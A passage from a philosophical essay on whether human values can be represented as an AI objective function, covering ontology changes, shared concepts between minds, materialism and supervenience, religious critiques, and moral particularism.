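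The method can also translate the goal of a believer whose old model includes a ghost that is content after a visit to its grave and lonely otherwise. In a model without ghosts, the closest match for "the ghost is content" is probably "someone has just visited the grave". The person would therefore keep visiting the grave under the translated goal, but no longer for the sake of the ghost.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that changes of ontology are a real problem, but thinks they give no reason to abandon utility functions. She also considers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework incomplete, because it doesn't specify the language in which agents describe events or how evidence should change desirabilities. She thinks the input to a value function should be the world, described in the terms in which the values are expressed. Someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, with many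 adjustable details. When they learn new physics, they keep this model and add an account of how the finer physical description fits into it.

A review of *The Pointers Problem* formalizes this idea. Every detailed hypothesis about the world has a map from its states to those of the rough model, and a detailed state gets the value of the rough state it maps to. The value function then applies to every hypothesis the agent might come to believe, as long as each one fits the rough model. Ghosts would still be a problem, because the states of a hypothesis without ghosts have to map to something in a model that contains them.

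Demski doubts that any single rough model is enough. He contrasts an economist's picture of the world, in which only the satisfaction of individuals has value, with a hippie's, in which people and things have good or bad energy. Someone may want to keep parts of both, and combining them takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy replies that people are only partly coherent, and that an AI system should learn how their preferences change over time as it would any other fact. So she also doesn't expect one fixed function to describe a person over a lifetime.

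Another reply is that most values survive a change of theory mostly intact. People liked warm houses when scientists believed that heat was a fluid, and liked them just as much afterwards. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still cares about their family, friends and work, none of which depended on ghosts. A crisis would occur only if a great many of a mind's values depended on one mistaken concept.

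This is a good reply for most people and most discoveries, but some concepts support many others. Suppose someone keeps their promises because they believe the dead are watching. If they lose this belief, they might keep their promises for the sake of the living, keep only the ones other people know about, or be unsure what to do. All three reactions are consistent with their past behavior. They might also distrust their first reaction and want time to think before anyone treated it as their true values.

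### Do different minds share their concepts?

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth suggests that even aliens could recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree provides information about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that links X₁ and X₂, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The paper calls this condition mediation.

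Alice can be sure of a translation if her variable also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that she can work out the variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a **natural latent**. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either of two chunks of the gas that are far apart, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk carry no further information about those in the other.

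The proof is short. Both chunks reveal the temperature, so it is part of what links them. Bob's variable must account for everything that links them, so it must determine the temperature. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice can be certain of a translation only if it would work in both cases, which is what redundancy requires. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

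This guarantee doesn't cover ghosts. If someone's belief in ghosts changes what they expect to observe, they and the helper make different predictions. If the belief doesn't change what they expect, no observation can reveal the ghost's mood, so redundancy fails. Happiness is sometimes covered, because many people's faces, voices and sleep each reveal roughly how happy they are, but someone may hide their misery from everyone. The guarantee is weakest for the hidden facts that make the pointers problem hard. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

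They point to human language, recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues as evidence that minds often share concepts in practice. That paper proposed the **Platonic Representation Hypothesis**, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Researchers can check whether two networks arrange the same items in similar ways.

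The evidence for the hypothesis now looks weaker than it did in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that longer lists of numbers produce more similarity by chance. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

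To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer lined up with their captions, measured how much similarity was left, and counted only similarity above that level. The trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared. But each item's close neighbours in image and text networks still overlapped well beyond chance, although the distances between neighbours did not match. With 1,000 items and 10 neighbours for each, chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 1%.

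*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also looks at how clusters of items join into larger groups, and finds that networks share these relations but not exact distances. It finds the same pattern when comparing video networks with text networks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and finds that they represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently. On a scale where 1 means identical, trained models scored 0.612 for similarity, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' common design rather than from what they learned about the world. Gröger and colleagues found that this scale, among others, gives inflated scores, but that seems unlikely to explain why training made the models less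 alike.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) also provides some evidence about people, from brain scans taken while they looked at different sets of pictures. Earlier methods usually needed everyone to see the same pictures to match one person's responses with another's. The new method learns to translate between two people's responses without shared pictures. It treats each person's responses as an arrangement of points and rotates one arrangement until it fits the other, recovering a common space from the brain data alone.

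These findings make it more plausible that an AI system and a person could both have concepts of trees, faces and perhaps grief. But the findings mostly concern which things are similar to each other, and a value function must specify its inputs more precisely. Smiling and happiness are surely closely related concepts in almost any mind that has learned about people, and a system that confused the two would make people smile whether or not they were happy.

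## Does modelling values as an objective assume materialism?

Modelling human values as a function does not in general assume materialism, though the charge that it does has some force when the function's inputs are limited to physical facts. A critic who believes in souls might argue that if happiness, love or holiness is not physical, perhaps no objective can include it, and that anyone who models human values as a function has already assumed that no such thing exists. The critic sees this as a deeper problem than that of a system that promotes smiles in place of happiness, which has the wrong input, because engineers might hope to find a better one.

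### Ranking worlds by the state of souls

A function's domain can include souls. Consider a dualist, someone who thinks that minds or souls are not physical. For a dualist, a complete description of a world has two parts, its physical state p and the state of everyone's soul. Imagine two worlds with every atom in the same place. In both, Anna tells her brother that she forgives him. In one world her soul does forgive him, and in the other she is only going through the motions. The dualist can write

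V(p, forgives) = 1 and V(p, pretends) = 0.

V is a value function like any other, but no function of p alone can equal it, because the two worlds have the same p but different values of V.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't assume materialism, because they allow outcomes of any kind. One of the earliest arguments from expected value concerns the fate of the soul. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up. Pascal treated eternal happiness as infinitely valuable, which violates the continuity axiom, but a believer who gave it a very large finite value could satisfy all four axioms.

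Existing AI systems don't take complete physical states as inputs either. A reward model takes text, which can mention souls, sins or ancestors. If raters dislike responses that mock a prayer, the reward model learns to give such responses low scores, and the engineers don't have to decide whether anyone hears the prayer.

No rater or sensor could tell whether Anna's soul forgave her brother, so a machine could not learn to act on V. Materialists who care about people they will never meet face the same specification problem.

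### Four combinations

The independence also holds in the other direction, since a materialist can deny that values fit on a numerical scale. Each combination of views has had a defender:

| | Values fit on one numerical scale | Values don't fit on one numerical scale |
|---|---|---|
| Materialist | J. J. C. Smart | Otto Neurath |
| Not a materialist | William Paley | John Finnis |

Smart, a twentieth-century philosopher, held that sensations are brain processes and that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Paley, an eighteenth-century clergyman, also treated happiness as a quantity, and thought pleasures differ only in duration and intensity. But he believed in God and an afterlife, and thought people should promote happiness because God wills it.

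Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neurath had earlier argued that planners can't reduce an economy to a single unit. Suppose they must choose between burning more coal and saving it by making people work harder. If they burn too much, later generations may freeze. Neither money nor hours of labour measures everything at stake, so Neurath thought the planners had to judge the two plans directly. He is an imperfect example, because people without a common unit might still manage to rank every plan, and his physicalism may have been a thesis about language and not about what exists. A clearer example would be a materialist who agrees with Raz that neither the lawyer's career nor the clarinettist's is better, since two lives can be impossible to rank even if both consist entirely of physical events.

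Finnis, a Catholic philosopher of law, holds that basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship can't be measured on a common scale, and that it therefore makes no sense to tell people to maximise the overall good. The objection that friendship can't be given a number is therefore separate from the objection that it isn't physical.

Some people suspect that materialists have nothing to rank. One example is a reader's question on AskPhilosophers, *Does strict materialism imply there is no such thing as intrinsic value?* The reader knows how good it feels to eat an ice cream, but can't define this goodness in physical terms or derive it from anything they know about the physical world. The reader concludes that if materialism is true, they can't rationally justify choosing an ice cream over setting themselves on fire.

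The conclusion doesn't follow. For most of history, people couldn't derive the behaviour of lightning from physics, but lightning was physical all along. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the reader's preference lacks a justification. The reader would still have the preference, and a function that gives 1 to the ice cream and 0 to the fire would still represent it.

### How a choice of variables can assume materialism

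An objective function assumes materialism when someone restricts its domain to physical facts and treats it as complete, as in reductive utility, the view Demski criticised. The dualist who cares whether Anna's forgiveness is real will reject such a function, because it must give physically identical worlds the same score.

Engineers more often restrict the variables to what they can measure, which is different from restricting them to what is physical. The exact positions of the molecules in a passenger's brain are physical, but the airport car can't measure them. The car can easily record how frightened the passenger claims to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and it could do so just as easily if fear turned out not to be physical.

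A reward based on travel time and jerk is no evidence that its designer is a materialist, because a devout engineer and an atheist would probably fit the car with the same sensors. The designer would be taking a philosophical position only if they also claimed that nothing else about the trip could matter.

### From supervenience to a function

A physical domain is enough if value supervenes on the physical, meaning that no two possible worlds differ in value without differing physically. Write p(w) for the complete physical state of a world w, and v(w) for its value. The assumption is that

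if p(w₁) = p(w₂), then v(w₁) = v(w₂).

We can now construct a function f whose inputs are physical states. For any physical state x, pick a world in that state and let f(x) be the value of that world. It doesn't matter which world we pick, because all the worlds in state x have the same value. So for every world,

v(w) = f(p(w)).

The converse also holds. If some f gives the value of every world from its physical state alone, then two worlds in the same physical state must have the same value. A physical value function therefore exists exactly when value supervenes on the physical.

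This argument doesn't show that the value of a world is a number. It could be a list of separate scores, or a position in a ranking where some worlds can't be compared, like Raz's two careers. Supervenience doesn't provide the further assumptions about the structure of values, such as completeness, that we would need to turn positions into numbers.

How far the supervenience extends also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could involve the same amount, the same method, the same trust from customers and all the same consequences, and yet be right.

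Weak supervenience requires only that acts in the same world be equally right if the facts about them are the same. It allows one possible world where the right acts maximise happiness and another where they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Each world then has its own function from the facts of an act to its rightness, but no single function covers both. Strong supervenience rules this out because it also applies to acts in different worlds. A machine that plans ahead compares possible futures, so it needs the same standard for all of them, which weak supervenience doesn't guarantee.

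### Moore's non-natural goodness

Some of the best-known opponents of materialism about value accept the step from supervenience to a function, even though it may look like materialism. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness is a simple, non-natural property that nobody can define in other terms, a view called **ethical non-naturalism**. But he also held that a thing's goodness "follows from the fact that it possesses certain natural intrinsic properties" (quoted in Polger, *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience*). This means that two things with exactly the same natural properties are equally good.

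The earlier argument also implies that there is a function from a thing's natural properties to its goodness. Moore could accept this function, and with it supervenience, but still reject reduction by insisting that goodness is something more than those properties.

Moore's view makes materialism hard to define. On one common definition, materialism is true of our world if any world that copies it physically, and contains nothing extra, is the same in every respect. Moore's goodness meets this definition, provided that everything it depends on is physical. If goodness follows from those physical properties in every possible world, a physical copy of our world will contain exactly as much goodness. The philosopher Terry Horgan concludes that the definition is too weak. He adds a requirement that every necessary connection between the physical and the non-physical have an explanation.

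Polger thinks that Horgan has misidentified the problem. Moore considered yellow just as simple and indefinable as goodness, but he counted yellow as a natural property, so being unanalysable can't be what makes goodness non-natural. Polger argues that a physicalist may accept some brute links, as long as they don't link to non-natural properties. Both philosophers still think that Moore's goodness is incompatible with physicalism, so they agree that value could depend completely on natural facts even if materialism about value were false.

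Polger also imagines a god who miraculously adds mental properties to things whenever they have certain physical properties. That world would have a function from physical states to mental ones, but hardly anyone would call it materialist.

However, Moore's position isn't enough to establish a purely physical value function. Moore counted pleasure as natural, so natural facts in his sense include facts about experiences. Supervenience is transitive, so if value supervenes on natural facts, and natural facts supervene on physical ones, then value supervenes on physical facts. Moore's ethics provides only the first premise. Deriving a physical value function therefore requires physical facts to fix everything that value depends on, but it doesn't require materialism about value itself.

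The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways this could fail. Two possible worlds might be identical in all natural respects but differ in how supernatural beings treat one another. Or goodness might be pleasantness, and pleasantness might be a fundamental feature of reality, so that two worlds could differ only in how much of it they contained. Someone who holds the second view rejects materialism but has an unusually simple numerical value function, the amount of pleasantness in the world.

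We could avoid such counterexamples by letting value depend on all properties, but then supervenience becomes trivial, because a difference in value is itself a difference in properties.

### Could consciousness be an omitted variable?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), argues that physical facts don't determine experience as strictly as materialism requires. He asks us to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything. Its inhabitants, whom philosophers call zombies, wince and complain when they burn their hands, but they feel no pain. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of this world without contradiction, and that it is therefore possible, though not actual. If so, experience doesn't supervene on the physical, and materialism is false.

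Suppose people value our world at 8 because of the conscious lives in it, and a zombie world, physically identical but without consciousness, at 0. A function of physical states must give both worlds the same number. The number with the smallest worst-case error is 4, which is wrong by 4 for each world. Adding more physical variables wouldn't reduce this error, because the omitted variable would be experience, and the worlds differ only in that.

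But Chalmers doesn't think that experience floats free of the brain in our world. He thinks that laws of nature connect them, much as other laws connect mass and gravity. Write e for the experiences in a world, and L for the laws that determine them, so that e = L(p). Then

V(p, e) = V(p, L(p)),

and the right-hand side depends only on p. In every world that obeys these laws, a function of physical states can therefore track experience exactly. A machine can't break the laws of nature, so none of its plans could lead to the zombie world. It could still put an end to experience, for example by killing everyone, but that would change p, and the function would register the loss.

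This works only if the function includes the right physical facts. Suppose a machine gradually replaces people's brain cells with chips that leave their behaviour unchanged. If the laws tie experience to living cells, these people lose their experience, and an objective based on behaviour doesn't reflect the loss, though one that depended on the cells could. Chalmers himself expects that experience would survive the replacement, because he thinks it depends on how the parts of a brain are organised. Nobody has settled which view is right. The practical danger is therefore that designers leave out a physical variable because they don't know the laws. The danger is the same if materialism is true but nobody knows which physical processes make up experience.

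The laws also have to determine experience completely. If they left something to chance, the same physical state could go with different experiences, and the function could give only an average over them. Some dualists believe that the soul is free in a way no law governs. If Anna's soul could either forgive her brother or not while every atom stayed the same, there would be no L for her, and a function of physical states alone would miss what matters even in the actual world. Anyone who believes in such souls needs to include them in the function's domain.

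Physicalists usually reply that the zombie world is impossible, even if we can imagine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of gold, whose atoms have 79 protons. Scientists had to discover this, and someone who has never heard of protons can imagine gold without them. Yet a substance whose atoms lacked 79 protons wouldn't be gold. Pain might likewise be a physical process, although nobody can tell this by thinking about what pain is like. If so, a physical copy of our world would contain the same pain, and a purely physical value function would omit nothing.

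Dualists answer that the two cases differ. When we imagine gold without protons, we are imagining another metal that looks like gold. We can't make the same mistake about pain, because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. Physicalists respond that people can think about the same brain process in two ways, from having it and from studying it, and that reflection alone can't show that both are about the same thing. They also point out that Chalmers's zombie double would write the same book about consciousness, for the same physical reasons. Chalmers accepts this and admits that it is strange, and the debate remains open.

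Most physicalists can't accept unrestricted supervenience either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism describes a world exactly like ours except for some additional pure experience that doesn't interact with anything. Physicalists usually allow that such a world is possible, because they think physicalism is true of our world but could have been false. If the additional experience were agony, that world would be worse than ours, but a function of physical states would give both the same score. Physicalists therefore have to limit the function to worlds that contain nothing beyond the physical, while Chalmers has to limit it to worlds with our laws. If either is right, the function still covers every future that people or machines could bring about.

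### What religious critics object to

The most developed religious criticism comes from the Catholic Church. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on human and artificial intelligence by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. It is mainly about what intelligence is, so readers have to infer its bearing on value functions.

Much of the note opposes reductive views of human beings. The dicasteries teach that body and soul form a single nature, and that people, though rooted in their bodies, transcend the material world through the soul. In their view, a person's worth rests on being created in the image of God, not on skills or achievements, and an unborn child or an unconscious person has it in full. If this is true, no purely physical account of people's worth is complete. But someone who accepts it can still rank outcomes,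 as Paley did.

The dicasteries also warn of "digital reductionism", in which people set aside whatever they can't quantify and eventually treat it as irrelevant because no formal system can compute it. A materialist could share this objection, since it concerns specification. The airport car's designer might forget about the passenger's fear because the sensors record only jerk, and this could happen whether or not fear is physical. A materialist could also share the warning against identifying a person with a set of data. The dicasteries apply it to social scoring, the practice of rating people by their past behaviour, and object that such scores leave no room for mercy or for the hope that people can change.

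The dicasteries come close to claiming that objectives carry hidden philosophical assumptions when they write in the note that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. That is plausible for a company that equates a good evening online with engagement. But it doesn't show that a numerical objective as such expresses materialism. The dicasteries don't reject objectives, and they consider it essential to identify which ones people have given to AI systems.

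In March 2026, the Vatican published the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which is about attempts to redesign or replace human beings. The commission objects to a view of technology that reduces everything to "pure 'fact'", the product of chance or necessity, for the powerful to exploit. This is again an objection to reduction, along with a moral complaint about how people act once they accept the reductive view.

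Two of the commission's other claims could be used to argue against representing values as an objective function. One is that every person has "infinite dignity". If we add this up as a quantity, saving two people is worth ∞ + ∞ = ∞, the same as saving one, so the sum gives a rescuer no reason to save both. But the commission describes dignity as a gift that everyone has, and a status like this fits better with limits on how anyone may treat a person than with a term in a sum.

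The commission also holds that each person is new and irreducible. A function that only adds up happiness omits this, because the total stays the same if one person disappears and an equally happy person takes their place. A function can account for who exists, but only if its domain includes particular people and not just their qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethical properties plausibly depend on features that different individuals could share. Someone who thinks a person's value lies partly in being that particular person would have to reject that claim.

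Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) says that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility means. He quoted this passage on 30 October in a speech to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). It matters mostly for the problem of specifying values. If people can understand the value of friendship only by having friends, a machine can't fully learn it from text, though it might still predict quite accurately what people with friends would say about it.

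Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that Russell was among the participants. Leo told them that a person on a target list or in a border control database may be "reduced to a mere data point", and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control. He also argued that the decisive question about AI is what it should serve, rather than what it can do. Russell raises much the same question in technical terms when he warns about omitted variables.

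These texts contain their own rankings. Leo XIV told the researchers that a reliable system that serves people is more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The International Theological Commission writes that any idea of development involves judging progress and regression against some ideal. Such judgements rank some outcomes above others, though they don't amount to a numerical scale and may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. A function can represent them if its outputs are positions in an incomplete ranking, and its inputs can include souls and dignity.

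## If values depend on physical facts, can the dependence be written down?

If a world's value depends entirely on its physical state, a function from physical states to values exists. But the proof that it exists gives no method for calculating its outputs. A machine that acts on people's behalf needs a rule it can apply, and there may be no usable rule for this function.

### A table with 10⁹⁰ rows

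The most direct way to write down a function is a table with a row for every possible input. Suppose that 300 features of a situation matter, that each is either present or absent, and that the table marks every combination as acceptable or unacceptable. Each added feature doubles the number of rows, so the table has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is billions for every atom in the observable universe. Even 300 features is not many, since computers usually store English text with eight yes-or-no digits per character, and 37 characters take up 296.

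A short rule can replace the table if it gives the same verdicts. For example, the five-word rule "Unacceptable whenever anyone is hurt" settles every row. But very few tables have a short rule. There are 2ᴺ different tables with N rows, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are at least 11 binary digits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by even that much.

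Human values can't be like most of these tables, because a brain can't store 10⁹⁰ separate verdicts. Anyone who can judge whatever situation comes up must rely on something far more compact. It is less clear that this is a code, meaning a rule that someone else could apply without already sharing the values.

### Kindness without a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules fully captures how people should live. He starts from Aristotle's remark that generalisations on this subject hold only for the most part. However carefully people draw up rules, he thinks, they will eventually meet a case where applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because no universal formula ever captured what they thought.

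His main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but "avoid upsetting people" is not a good rule for being kind. Sometimes a decision will upset one person, but what matters is that another person has a right to it. A kind person has to recognise these cases, so nobody can be fully kind without being fair. The same reasoning applies to every other virtue, so a complete rule for kindness would have to contain a rule for all of them.

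McDowell thinks that no code can rank considerations in advance, for example by putting rights above feelings, in a way that suits every predicament. Someone might miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The party and the friend's trouble are both facts about the evening, and this person sees the trouble as the one that matters. In McDowell's view, knowing how to live consists largely in seeing which fact is important.

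He also denies that good people always weigh considerations against each other. In his view, when courage requires someone to face a danger, the danger gives them no reason at all to run away, rather than a weaker one. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't express this, because danger lowers the score by the same amount in every situation. A function whose weights change with the situation could, but someone would have to state how the weights change.

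McDowell argues that people can act consistently without following a formula, though many assume there must be one, even if the person can't say what it is. He uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to keep adding 2 writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit both the rule the teacher had in mind and a rule that changes at 1000. McDowell thinks teachers needn't worry about this, but that their confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not on a formula hidden in the pupil's mind. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't object to moral judgement for depending on it too.

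This argument removes one reason for thinking that a moral code must exist, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Arithmetic does have a code, after all, and a calculator can add 2 until its display runs out of room. McDowell's claim that exceptions will always turn up is plausible for any code short enough for people to write and discuss. It is harder to assess for a rule with billions of parts, which nobody could build in 1979.

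### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

McDowell's view is an important source of **moral particularism**, which plays down the role of principles in morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses killing to illustrate the motivation for this view. A principle against killing needs an exception for self-defence, and that exception needs its own exception for people who overreact. Particularists expect the exceptions to continue indefinitely. Some of them also think that the same feature can count against one act and in favour of another. Lying normally counts against an act, but in a bluffing game it may be part of the fun.

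According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism may be a more cautious one, in which some moral principles exist but good judgement doesn't depend on them. Principles would then be crutches that a morally sensitive person could do without.

Particularists often support their view with the **shapelessness** thesis, which holds that the things an evaluative word applies to share no pattern that we could describe without evaluative words. Väyrynen quotes several philosophers on this in *Shapelessness in Context*. Margaret Little notes that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt or leaving a person off a guest list, while a spinal tap is painful but not cruel. Simon Kirchin considers a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate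 would harm her teeth, and sharing may still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings.

McDowell pointed out in 1981 that shapelessness is compatible with supervenience. In the table, the same row always gets the same verdict, but the rows marked "cruel" might follow no pattern that anyone could describe in terms of the 300 features. If cruelty is shapeless in this way, an engineer who didn't already understand it could study physical descriptions of a thousand cruel acts and still be unable to pick out the next one.

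### The argument from learning

The best-known argument against shapelessness comes from three philosophers, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). It goes roughly as follows, where "natural" means anything that isn't moral:

1. Two worlds that are alike in every natural respect are also alike morally.
2. Every right act therefore has some complete natural description that guarantees it is right. If we call these descriptions N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, then any act that fits N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or one of the others is right.
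3. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples, and then apply it correctly to acts they have never come across.
4. If N₁, N₂, N₃ and the rest had nothing in common, the examples would give learners nothing to carry over to new acts.
5. The descriptions must therefore share a pattern, and the statement that acts with this pattern are right is a moral principle.

The second step provides only an endless list, much like the table, and the argument depends on learning to turn the list into a principle. Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept that the pattern may be enormously complicated and that new facts can reverse a verdict. We may think it was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. They think this illustrates how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive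 information.

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general conclusions from examples, supports part of the fourth step. Harman and Kulkarni (2011), in *Statistical learning theory as a framework for the philosophy of induction*, explain that a class of rules is learnable, in a precise sense, exactly when its **VC dimension** is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can sort in every possible way. For example, it is 1 for the class of all rules of the form "an act is wrong if it causes more than a certain amount of harm". Some of these rules classify a given act as wrong and others don't, but none can classify the milder of two acts as wrong and the more harmful one as acceptable. A few examples are therefore enough to narrow down the threshold.

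If every table over 300 features is a candidate, the VC dimension is 2³⁰⁰. That is finite, but the number of examples a learner needs grows with the VC dimension, and a million rows wouldn't help predict the next one. Children learn the word "cruel" from far fewer examples, so they must favour some tables from the start.

But this doesn't show that the tables they favour follow a principle that anyone could state in natural terms. McDowell anticipated the argument from learning, and agrees that pupils learn remarkably well from little teaching. But he argues that a hidden formula wouldn't explain their success, because we would then have to explain how the pupil guessed the right formula from so few examples. He thinks pupils succeed because people share a human nature and a way of life, which lead them to see the same similarities. In the language of learning theory, that shared background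 narrows the choice of tables.

### Prototypes, defaults and jade

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) collects other accounts of how people could learn a word without finding anything that all its instances share. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn the typical features of birds, such as flying, and then judge how typical a new animal is. John Horty explains the same ability by default assumptions. People assume that a bird can fly, and drop the assumption when they hear that the bird is a penguin. Jay Garfield objects that a pattern simple enough to learn ought to be simple enough to state, yet hardly anyone has tried to state one for a word like "game".

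Tsu also gives an example in the spirit of McDowell. In China, an adult who dances in colourful clothes in front of elderly parents may be showing filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they are pious.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that it would be incredible for people to apply a word so consistently to things with nothing in common. Tsu answers with the word "jade", which people apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. Every piece of jade does have the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but nobody denied that we can join the items on a list with "or", and such a list doesn't codify anything. Tsu adds that jadeite and nephrite may count as similar or different depending on how we measure similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith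 never say which measure they mean.

The replies about prototypes and defaults still imply that there is a pattern to learn. Suppose an animal counts as a bird if it has at least three of five typical features. One bird might have the first three, another the last three, and a third all except the middle one, so no feature belongs to all of them. But the rule fits on one line and classifies all 32 possible combinations of features. Someone who learns the prototype has therefore learned a pattern, even though the birds share no single feature. The same is true of someone who learns a list of defaults and their exceptions.

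Tsu later changed his defence. *Can the Canberrans' Supervenience Argument Refute Shapeless Moral Particularism?* (2016) defends the argument of the "Canberrans" (Jackson, Pettit and Smith) against objections from Garfield, Dancy and McDowell, including some Tsu had relied on earlier. He now objects that the Canberrans use an "overly permissive conception of 'shape'", so the patterns they establish are not the kind of principle that particularists reject. Tsu seems right to distinguish the two. The argument from learning makes it likely that moral verdicts have some regularity that a finite mind can pick up, but it gives little reason to expect a principle that people could write down and give to an engineer.

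### Shapelessness outside ethics

Some philosophers think shapelessness reveals something special about values, for example that they can't be natural properties. Väyrynen argues that it doesn't, because many ordinary words are shapeless too. People have tried and failed to define "horse" or "red" without using those words or close relatives of them. We probably also can't say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain. An organism can develop a normal body part even after researchers disable a gene involved in building it, because other genes take over. So we may not be able to identify every instance of that part by the genes and molecules that produce it.

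Nobody concludes that horses or body parts are not physical, so even if no one can say what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel", that isn't evidence that cruelty is anything more than physical facts. Väyrynen thinks the examples of cruelty and kindness show at most that we can't define evaluative words in other terms, which many philosophers who consider values natural already accept.

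McDowell might welcome this conclusion, since he thinks that even mathematics depends on shared human practices. But then he can't use shapelessness to set values apart from everything else. Väyrynen also doubts that anyone has given a direct argument for the thesis. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen found no one explicitly defending a stronger conclusion than that values may be shapeless for all we know, and he replies that, for all he knows, they may just as well not be.

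### Moore's open question and Davidson's missing laws

Supervenience means that values never differ unless something physical also differs. Reduction is the stronger claim that values are nothing more than physical facts. Two famous arguments are meant to counter reduction while still allowing values to depend on physical facts.

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore used the **open question argument** against the claim that goodness is a natural property, such as pleasantness. Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If goodness were pleasantness, they would only be asking whether a pleasant experience is pleasant. Moore thought the same test would rule out every other natural property.

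The usual reply is that the test shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they can still refer to the same property. Goodness could turn out to be identical to some natural property, just as gold turned out to be the element with 79 protons. The weak point of this reply is that philosophers, unlike chemists studying gold, disagree about what would settle the question.

Even if Moore is right, his argument has no bearing on whether values can be codified. As Väyrynen notes, Moore allowed that all good things might share some natural property. If all and only pleasant experiences were good, a one-line rule would identify every good experience, even if goodness could not be reduced to pleasantness.

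In 1970, the philosopher Donald Davidson defended nearly the opposite combination for the mind. His **anomalous monism** holds that every mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. A passenger's decision to take a taxi is an event in the passenger's brain, yet no exact law specifies which brain events are decisions to take taxis. Davidson argued that we attribute beliefs and desires to people in a way that makes them reasonably rational overall. If someone picks up an umbrella, we conclude that they expect rain only because we assume they want to stay dry. Physics has no such standard of rationality, so he thought mental and physical descriptions of people could never match exactly.

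One reply starts from supervenience, which Davidson accepted for the mind. If it holds across all possible worlds, then anyone in exactly the same physical state and surroundings as a given person would make the same decision. This is an exact generalisation from the physical to the mental, but it covers a single state that will probably never occur again, so it is more like one row in a table of physical states and decisions than a law. If Davidson's argument succeeds, it rules out a compact and exact rule but not such a table.

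It also allows for rules that hold most of the time. Burns usually hurt, and doctors can rely on this without a strict law. A machine that only predicts what people want could do well with such rules, but one that searches for the highest score may, as in the models with narrow spikes, end up in exactly the unusual cases where they fail.

### What Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements

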